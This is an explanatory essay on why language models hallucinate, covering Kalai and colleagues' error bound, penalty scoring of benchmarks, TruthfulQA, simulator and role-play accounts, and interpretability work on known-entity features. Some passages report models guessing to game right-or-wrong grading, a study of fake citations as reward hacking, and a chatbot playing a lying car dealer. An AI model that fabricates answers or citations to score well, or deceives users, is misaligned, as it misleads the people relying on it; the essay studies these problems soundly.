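error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

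The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample. The table below shows the calculation of the bound when s is 20%, w is 364 and δ is zero.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for wrong answers (2/w) | Allowance for sampling | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 90.3% | none |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |

The theorem guarantees no minimum error rate with 10,000 examples, but with 100 million it guarantees one close to the full 20%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate of about 20.1% or less with 100 million examples, so the bound is nearly as strong as possible.

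These rates are averages weighted by how often each question comes up in the text. Einstein's birthday comes up often and a stranger's hardly ever, so a model with a 20% error rate could be right about nearly everyone famous and wrong about nearly everyone else. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes simulations in which Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training set was novel, and the hallucination rate changed as the 2024 result predicts.

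### What the result assumes, and what abstention does to it

The theorem about one-offs covers arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next person's. Kalai and Vempala distinguish these from systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules. For example, a model that has learned to add can correctly work out a sum that never appeared in its training data.

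The theorem also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, and that people ask each question as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail or when the corpus contains falsehoods. This seems reasonable, but the formula applies only to the idealised case.

*Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions one might draw from the 2024 result: that a calibrated model will hallucinate at all, and that it will do so at roughly the rate of missing facts. Both depend on an error term being small. Without an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts, that term grows with the corpus, and once the corpus is large enough, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

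A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. Suppose the corpus always gives a date, but the model outputs "I don't know" for everyone it has not seen. Its error rate is zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model is miscalibrated. All of its output scores above the threshold, but only about 80% of real text does, so δ is 0.2, which cancels the 20% from the one-offs.

This model has also stopped imitating its corpus. Obituary writers usually know when the person was born and say so. A model that imitates them learns to state a date, even when it cannot learn which date is right.

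Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Post-training could teach a chatbot to say "I don't know" more often. But right-or-wrong scoring favours any guess, however unlikely, over "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues found this scoring in nine of the ten influential tests they examined. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" could earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

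They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper's figure of 2 is a mistake, because a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

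| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

India's JEE and NEET entrance exams work like this, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers had also used penalties in specialised tests of hallucination. The new proposal is to add penalties to the mainstream tests that developers compete on, and to state the threshold openly. If the threshold is hidden, whether the model should answer depends on a number it hasn't been given.

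Training can apply the same idea. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence with its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between that number and the stated confidence. A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 if stated with 90% confidence and −0.01 if stated with 10% confidence. The program can later withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the level the user wants.

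*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests whether models act on the confidence they state. It gives models different penalties without revealing the best threshold, then compares their scores with what they could have scored by following their stated confidence. It reports a gap between the two.

### How current models score when errors cost points

In OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The comparison shows how much the scoring rule matters. The last two columns below rescore the results with penalties, which did not apply when the models took the test.

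| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Net score, penalty of 1 | Net score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini wins by two points. It also gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Two months later, in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test that does penalise errors. It awards a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Net scores run from −100 to 100. In early results described in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, only five models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 13. By June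 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 40 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with 67 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct. For Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on this test, that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%.

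Other models have very different hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Carbon, on its medium setting, has a rate of only 4%, whereas Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88% on the older version. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model could achieve 0% by declining every question. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B. A model's rate can also rise when it gives more right answers. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered some of the questions it now declines, its rate would go up, because the same number of wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

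A good calibration score doesn't show that a model is accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence in their answers to 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline. Kalai and colleagues point out that even a model that was always wrong would be perfectly calibrated if it always stated 0% confidence.

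The mainstream tests have only partly changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the company's overall ranking, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Several other tests in the ranking are pass-or-fail. A separate index from the company comes closer to the 2025 proposal. It takes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine right-or-wrong tests, and adds an option to decline.

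### Do incentives really explain it?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, the most direct published reply to the 2025 paper, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject that paper's whole explanation and argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They write that a transformer always has to produce a next token, so to call this "guessing" is to assume a choice that the model lacks. They also argue that a low probability reflects only a lack of statistical precedent, not uncertainty about the world. As a remedy, they propose a separate program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the answer if the claim fails.

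The point about withholding is weaker than it looks, because a model can produce the tokens "I don't know", and gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions on SimpleQA. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate this objection and say that such answers are just another learned pattern. They may be right, but a learned pattern still prevents false answers if it appears mostly on questions the model would have got wrong. The large differences between models on AA-Omniscience also suggest that developers can greatly reduce the problem without an external checker.

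Their stronger point is that rewarding "I don't know" helps only if something available to the model separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. The example of a program that never hallucinates doesn't show that language models can make this distinction, because the program can simply check its database. We would need experiments on language models themselves to find out whether they have such a signal.

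*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests the role of incentives by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models from different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had real but obscure ones, and some had no correct source. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in base models.

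This fits the idea that later training can make false statements more common. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be greatest where the incentive to invent was strongest, and it wasn't. The increase may instead have come from post-trained models being better at following instructions, including an instruction to provide sources. He concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, since a proper test would require changing the reward during training.

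### The proposal to say "shameless guesses"

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander (2026) writes that he hates the word "hallucinations" because it makes AI systems sound crazy, or at least incomprehensible. He thinks these systems say false things for the same reason he used to fill in "C" on multiple-choice tests when he didn't know the answer.

He admits that he wouldn't make some guesses as a student. When a history test asked who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, he never wrote "John Smith", although a one-in-10,000 chance of being right beats none. Embarrassment keeps most people from making such guesses, but "AIs have no shame." He is also responding to people who treat hallucinations as proof that a language model is a blind pattern-matcher. By calling hallucinations "shameless guesses", he presents them as something nearly every student has done.

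His account of training is less convincing. He writes that "guessing correctly is rewarded, guessing incorrectly isn't punished", and applies this to pretraining. But the next-token loss does penalize wrong guesses, because any probability the network puts on a wrong token is probability it can't put on the right one.

In one of his own examples, the sentence "I went out with my friend Mr. ..." needs a surname, and he suggests guessing "Smith". Suppose that 100 surnames are equally common. Pretraining reduces average loss, so it discourages the model from strongly favoring one surname. A model that gives each surname a probability of 1% has an average loss of 4.61, while a model that puts 50% on "Smith" and shares the rest equally has an average loss of 5.24.

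Alexander is right that the network can't leave the question blank. It has to assign probability to some answer, and it gives "I don't know" a share only where people tend to write it. But his description fits exams and benchmarks with right-or-wrong grading much better than it fits pretraining, which doesn't use that grading. Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer loses no more points than a blank.

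The birthday answers also sound certain because the reader doesn't see the network's probabilities. A network might give each date an accurate probability of 1/365, but the sampling program then picks one date and prints it without showing how unlikely it was to be right.

In ordinary use, "guess" brings back the aim at truth that critics object to in "hallucination". Someone who guesses a birthday is trying to get it right, while a novelist who gives a character a birthday isn't guessing. If a base model guesses anything, it guesses the next piece of text, so "Sydney" would be a good guess in the Australian corpus. The word suits a chatbot better if its developers trained it on questions with right answers, because those answers set a target outside the text.

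Alexander goes too far in calling the output the model's "real best guess". DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts. Someone with a best guess would normally repeat it, so the changing dates look more like random draws. "Guess" still has an advantage over "hallucination" because it conveys that the answer has weak support and doesn't suggest a failure of perception.

### Is an error that good imitation predicts a malfunction?

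Critics of the term "hallucination" say that a false answer can be a successful imitation. The birthday case supports them only with a qualification, because the training text in the proof contains no false birthdays. A perfect copy of that text's distribution would never produce one, so a false date is an imperfect imitation.

However, a model can't avoid that shortfall by learning better from the same text, unless it abstains more than the text does. When a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it still rains on some of those days, and we wouldn't say the forecaster had malfunctioned. A base model's false answer about a stranger isn't a malfunction either, so premise 3 holds in this case.

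DeepSeek-V3 was a finished chatbot, though, and the user had told it to answer only if it knew, so it failed to follow the user's instructions when it gave a date. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI, in the guidelines for its own models, likewise says that indicating uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. A false birthday from a chatbot can therefore be a failure, but the failure is that the chatbot answered at all, which is quite unlike Macbeth seeing a dagger.

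Other errors are closer to malfunctions. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The word was in the question, so the model wasn't missing any fact. They attribute the error to a poor model. One difficulty is that the network receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, went through the letters and correctly counted one D.

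Models can also fail to use facts they have. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. They asked models from four companies which scientist matched. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

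Hu and colleagues explain the error as a common association overriding the detail that matters. In their illustrative example, a description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, and the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still answer "Einstein" because his name so often occurs with the theory. They infer this mechanism from the pattern of answers and did not observe it inside the models. If they are right, the error is much closer than a false birthday to what the predictive account of perception calls a hallucination, because a strong expectation outweighed evidence the model had been given.

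## Repeated myths and reviews of films that do not exist: what the model imitates

A model that states a false birthday is imitating its training text poorly if every birthday in that text is correct, but a model that repeats a popular myth can be imitating the text accurately, because people often write myths down.

### A test made of misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions designed to draw out falsehoods that models copy from human text. The paper calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability given the text the model learned from. For example, people repeat the myth that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building would kill anyone it hit, and OpenAI's GPT-3 answered "You would be killed" when asked about it. Other errors come from learning the text badly. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643,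 an error that people don't commonly write.

Larger models fit their training text better. Lin and colleagues therefore expected them to get more multiplications right and to repeat more myths.

To build the test, they wrote questions that they thought some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without trying them out first. They judged answers by literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false. Any answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful, even "No comment". A model could therefore score 100% for truthfulness by never answering, so they also recorded whether each answer was informative.

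For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions with internet access and about two minutes for each. Of those answers, 94% were truthful and 87% were both truthful and informative. The table shows GPT-3's results on the same two measures.

| Version of GPT-3 | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
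| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truth | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| 175 billion, with a prompt discouraging truth | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

With the standard prompt, larger versions of the model were less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Models from other developers showed the same trend. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

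The last column complicates this. "You smash a mirror" is true only because it gives no information. Of the smallest GPT-3's answers, 22.8% were truthful but uninformative in this way, compared with 2.2% for the largest. Among informative answers, about one in five were truthful at every model size. GPT-3's score therefore fell largely because the larger versions gave fewer uninformative answers. The multiple-choice version of the test is better evidence for the prediction, since vagueness helps less there. Larger models did worse on that version too, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

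Lin and colleagues also checked whether something else about the questions caused the false answers. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the phrasing was not the problem. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores. Larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones, even though nobody had filtered the questions against them. This evidence is indirect, because none of it measures how often the false answers occur in the training text. Some answers also look more like inventions than myths. When asked which albums are illegal in the United States, GPT-J named *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* and *Abbey Road*.

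### Why repeating a myth is not inventing anything

People made up the claim about the penny and repeated it, which is why GPT-3 gave it a high probability. Slade and Bentall's definition of hallucination requires an experience without an appropriate stimulus. If training text counts as anything like a stimulus, there was plenty of it behind this answer. A person who made the same claim would be repeating hearsay, and nobody would think they were hallucinating.

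The word fits no better in its narrower technical sense, which is output unfaithful to its source. A summary that repeated the penny claim from an article would be faithful to that article. The penny answer is a hallucination only under the broad definitions, which count any fluent false statement.

This is a good case for premise 3. As with "Sydney" in the Australian corpus, a base model that gave the myth a low probability where people usually repeat it would imitate their writing less well.

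### What happened to the finding

Larger models did not keep getting worse, so better imitation does not always mean more myths. Lin and colleagues later added results for four newer models with different training or better-filtered text. All improved on the original GPT-3. On the multiple-choice version, for which WebGPT had no results, the largest models in the other families began to improve with size. The gains were slow. A straight-line extrapolation suggested that one family would need 10²⁰ parameters to reach 48%, compared with 95% for people, though Lin and colleagues expected faster progress.

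Search and human feedback helped more. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that when GPT-3 could use a web browser, larger versions gave more answers that were both truthful and informative. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly improved its performance. OpenAI had not checked whether the data for that training contained TruthfulQA questions.

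Later training does not always help. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models before and after similar training and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%. Most of the drop came from training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning. Whether accuracy rises or falls evidently depends on what the examples and ratings reward.

In January 2025 Evans, Chua and Lin released *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, in which a model chooses between one true answer and one false one. They thought the best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. They also reported that among base models, which have had no post-training, larger ones now seem to do better than smaller ones. Base models still scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training raises scores considerably.

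It is uncertain why the trend reversed in base models. One possibility is that a large corpus contains corrections as well as myths. Lin and colleagues took many of their true answers from Wikipedia, which has a page of common misconceptions. A model that is better at telling kinds of text apart may give corrections more weight when a question reads like a quiz about misconceptions. Another possibility is that newer corpora contain the test itself, which has been public since 2021.

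Current scores are hard to interpret because models may have become good at the test without becoming more truthful. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) tried to check this with a fresh set of equivalent questions, but could not write them for the whole test because the version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues used as a filter is no longer available.

The form of an answer also gives clues to whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers in the 2025 version, such as length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Negation was the most useful clue, because the truth about a superstition is often that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs. A good score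 on the uncleaned set is weak evidence that a model resists myths. This problem does not affect the GPT-3 results in the table, because GPT-3 wrote its own answers.

### Spock reviews a film he cannot have seen

With myths, the training text is wrong, but Stuart Armstrong found a case in which imitation could go wrong even if every writer in the corpus were honest. In *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023), he asked ChatGPT to review films that do not exist, in the voices of characters known for telling the truth, including Spock, the logical science officer from *Star Trek*. ChatGPT wrote the reviews, though Armstrong points out that a truthful character might have been expected to say that he hadn't heard of the film, or hadn't seen it and could only go by the title.

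Armstrong attributes the result to what people post online. Those who haven't seen a film mostly say nothing about it, so the answers come from those who have. People also rarely ask about films that don't exist.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people read a forum post asking what a film is like. Thirty have seen it, and 28 of them reply. Of the 970 who haven't, two reply to say so. A program that imitated all the readers would say "I haven't seen it" 97% of the time, but one that imitated only the replies would say it in two cases out of 30, or about 7%. Even if all 30 replies are honest, the second program reproduces the confidence of people who had watched the film, though it hasn't watched the film itself.

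"Imitation" is therefore ambiguous. Imitating Spock well would mean admitting ignorance, and imitating a page of reviews well would mean reviewing the film.

### Simulators and role play

Armstrong was responding to the pseudonymous writer Janus's 2022 account of language models as simulators. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop the idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. The simulator is the language model together with the program that samples from it. The characters it produces, which they call simulacra, can appear to have beliefs and aims, but the simulator has none.

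Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot hasn't picked one, and each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. When the person gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way. The text so far is compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They acknowledge that a chatbot could commit to an object in the game by writing it down where the player can't see it.

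Several people who commented on Armstrong's post thought his example did not refute the simulator account. A request for a review in the style of Spock implies that Spock has watched the film, so ChatGPT could be simulating a Spock who lives in a world where the film exists. Since Spock is fictional, it is hard to say which world would be the right one to simulate.

This is a fair reply about Spock, because a user who asks for such a review probably wants a pastiche, and a pastiche isn't a false statement. But if one can always choose the simulated world afterwards to match the output, the account doesn't predict the output. One of the commenters who defended the account granted that "reframing is possible in essentially all cases."

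Armstrong's other example involves no character. He failed to get ChatGPT to make up details about an imaginary website. When he then asked it to compare that site with a second imaginary one, it confidently described both. Questions that compare two websites are nearly always about real ones.

The role-play account is more useful for sorting false statements. People say false things because they believe them, because they want to deceive, or because they tend to make things up. According to Shanahan and colleagues, only making things up applies literally to a chatbot, but a chatbot can play characters who are mistaken or who deceive. If developers finished training a model before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the model names France as champions, it is playing someone who is honest and well informed as of 2018.

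They also suggest how to tell the cases apart. If you ask the chatbot the same question repeatedly, its answers will vary widely if it is making things up, but hardly at all if it is playing an honest character with a false belief. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but its story should change with the listener. In their example, a chatbot playing a crooked car dealer should lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who plays both buyers can therefore detect the deception.

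By this test, DeepSeek-V3 was making things up when it gave three different birthdays for the same man. The answer that France are champions and the myth of the deadly penny should come back mostly unchanged each time. The test can fail if the sampling program always picks the most likely token, because it will then repeat a baseless guess word for word. Shanahan and colleagues also restrict their account to base models, and say it is unclear how well it applies after reinforcement learning.

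On this account, a chatbot that names France is giving a good performance of a person with an outdated belief, not hallucinating. A chatbot that invents a birthday is performing badly if its role is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, because such an assistant would admit to not knowing. So even critics who say a false answer can be a successful imitation need to specify what the model is imitating. An invented film review, for example, is a good imitation of a web page but not of a careful assistant.

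### Answering questions about a missing blog post

The AI researcher Beth Barnes doubts that calling a language model a simulator adds much to the plainer description that it predicts the next token as it would appear in the training data. In *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, she warns that the word "simulator" encourages people to imagine the model working out what would happen in the world. If someone asked for the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, she suggests, the model might write what people would have written if they had made the results up.

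Her most interesting case is what she calls "offscreen text hallucination". A prompt asked the model to answer questions about a blog post on language models, but the post did not exist and the prompt gave only a title, "The Future Of NLP". (NLP is natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language.) When asked about the history of the field, the model answered that the post mentions how rapidly NLP has evolved over the past few decades.

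Of all the errors so far, this looks most like a human hallucination, because the model describes an object as if it were present when it isn't. Yet Barnes explains it partly as ordinary imitation. Some web pages lose text that was inside an image or that software stripped out, so a model trained on those pages learns from discussions of missing text. If she is right, an error that looks like a misperception can come from accurate prediction of damaged documents. One commenter said that he would have made up the contents too, because the prompt seemed to invite it.

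Barnes expects this kind of error to be easier to fix than most. She argues that copying a quotation from the prompt and making one up are quite different operations for the network, so it would be surprising if nobody could tell which was happening. A simulator enthusiast had told her that training could not teach a model the difference, because the model simulates someone reading a page in both cases.

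### Predicting a mistake without sharing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejects both "imitator" and "simulator". In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page listing products of two primes, each followed by the primes. The page's author can choose 53 and 59, multiply them and write "3127, 53, 59". A model that reads from left to right sees 3127 first and has to factor it to predict what follows.

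The training loss is lower for a model that can find the prime factors. A model that has learned only that the smaller factor of 3127 is a prime no greater than its square root has 16 candidates. If it gives each a probability of 1/16, its loss on that factor is 2.77 (using natural logarithms), while a model that can factor the number gives 53 a probability near 1 and has a loss near zero. Imitation in the everyday sense is much easier, since a program could pick any two primes and print a line that looks just as genuine.

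Most text is less tidy, but Yudkowsky thinks the same holds for the results section of a scientific paper or a news story about the day's events. He borrows an image from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which text is the shadow of whatever caused it. Suppose a diary entry says that the writer left her umbrella at home and spent the afternoon in wet shoes, but never mentions rain. A model that has learned to connect these details with rain will still predict the next sentence better than one that hasn't.

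Yudkowsky applies this to human error as well. If a child forgets to carry the one and writes 47 + 38 = 75, a good predictor of the child's homework gives 75 a high probability, even if it is good at addition. He compares the predictor to an actress who can accurately portray every mistake of an error-prone character without being likely to make any of them herself.

This weakens premise 2. Training a model to continue text may also lead it to represent the world, because what people wrote depends partly on what happened in the world. Scott Alexander argues similarly in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that at the level where an AI is predicting tokens, a person is predicting sense data, and we don't conclude that people grasp nothing else.

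However, Yudkowsky's title is a claim about the models, and he supports it with an argument about the training task. One commenter objected that hardly anyone disputes that the task is prediction, but it doesn't follow that the trained network is a predictor in Yudkowsky's sense. A task can require more than a network ever learns, and Yudkowsky himself says that models obviously won't factor products of large primes.

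If the largest GPT-3 had held the right answers to TruthfulQA's questions and was merely playing misinformed people, a prompt encouraging truth should have brought those answers out. The prompt raised its truthful answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so the added answers were mostly noncommittal. The gap that Evans, Chua and Lin report between newer base models and chatbots fits the role-playing explanation better, since post-training seems to draw out accurate answers that base models of similar ability give less often. Post-training may also have taught the chatbots some of those answers.

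Even a perfect predictor of text would repeat falsehoods from its corpus. If the corpus usually named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model with complete information about Australia would still usually write "Sydney", unless the context showed which sentences were reliable. A program that samples from a base model prints the predicted mistake, and the reader sees no sign that the network had information pointing to the right answer.

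The film reviews leave the same doubt, because a review could have been the most likely text to follow Armstrong's request whether or not ChatGPT had information that the film did not exist.

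## Known and unknown names: whether a model can tell that it does not know

We can't tell from the wording of a made-up film review whether anything inside ChatGPT marked the film as unfamiliar, but researchers with access to a network can look for such a mark directly. If one exists and sometimes fails, a false answer may come from a malfunctioning part. That would count against premise 3, the claim that a system built for imitation does not misfire when its imitation turns out to be false.

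Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a detailed search of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A network processing text produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a second network to rewrite these lists as combinations of features, which are patterns that each tend to appear with one kind of content, such as sport or a person's name. They then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced a given answer. They tested each map by turning features up or down and checking whether the answer changed.

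### Declining by default

The researchers first had the model continue plain text that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". The model had no information about anyone of that name, and it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". This is reasonable imitation, since a sentence like that nearly always ends with a sport. When they asked the same question as a user in a chat, the model's reply was an apology that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin.

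Their map of the apology has four steps.

1. Features for sport push the answer towards the name of a sport, which is what happened in the plain text.
2. Features that respond to the layout of a chat activate a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer".
3. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to come on by default whenever a name appears, strengthen that group.
4. The "can't answer" group outweighs the sport features, and the reply begins with an apology.

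Because of the second step, the chatbot declines every question by default. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, calls this finding counter-intuitive, because chatbots are better known for answering too readily.

Something must therefore suppress the "can't answer" group when the chatbot does have an answer. The researchers found it by asking which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features specific to Jordan activated more general features for known names and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the chatbot replied "Basketball".

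If this account is right, artificially turning up the "known answer" features should make the chatbot invent things. When the researchers did this during the Batkin question, the chatbot named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned the features down during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other interventions worked less well. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the chatbot decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

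### A familiar name and the wrong paper

The mechanism may also explain an error that the researchers had not induced. They asked the chatbot to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, the former OpenAI researcher who called language models dream machines. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said that it couldn't confidently name one.

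Once the chatbot had begun to answer, the choice of paper was a sensible guess, because Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field. It answered at all because his name activated several "known answer" features, which held back the "can't answer" group. These features were less active than with Jordan's name, and none were active with Batson's. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the chatbot declined to answer about Karpathy.

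So the chatbot seems to have responded to a familiar name as if it had the fact the user wanted. Text that often mentions a person usually contains facts about them too, but a particular fact can still be rare or missing even when the name is common in the training text. DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai might have the same cause, since a researcher's name appears on many papers but his birthday appears on few pages, though confirming this would require examining the model's internals.

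The study calls such errors "misfires" of the mechanism, and misfiring is the feature that premise 1 takes from human hallucination. The word fits the Karpathy answer better than it fits "Pickleball", where the network was continuing a sentence and no brake was operating.

### Michael Joordan and the Turquoise Submarine

Earlier work had found similar signals in models that anyone can download. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They acknowledge that a lucky guess could put a name in the wrong group, but they needed only a reasonable separation between the two.

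They found features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a list of activations x from a small number of directions:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, the number a in front of it is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. For any one token, most of the a's are zero.

To find features for known names, they scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known players and 5% of unknown ones, for example, would score 0.85. They ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories, so a feature that responded only to famous basketball players would rank low. To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.

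In the model with 2 billion parameters, the winning "known" feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The winning "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" feature was also active more often, and the "known" feature less often, on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

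They then tested whether the features affect what a chatbot does. To turn a feature up, they added a multiple of its direction to the activations:

x_new = x + αd

On 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the "unknown" feature made the smaller chatbot decline almost every time. Altering the network so that no part of it could write in that feature's direction greatly reduced refusals. One question was about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The unaltered chatbot declined to answer, but it made up an answer when the "known" feature was turned up.

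Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the effect to components called attention heads, which normally carry facts from the position of a name to the position where the answer begins. These heads draw on the name more when the model knows it. Turning up the "unknown" feature weakened this transfer even for famous names, so the feature interferes with recall as well as making an apology more likely.

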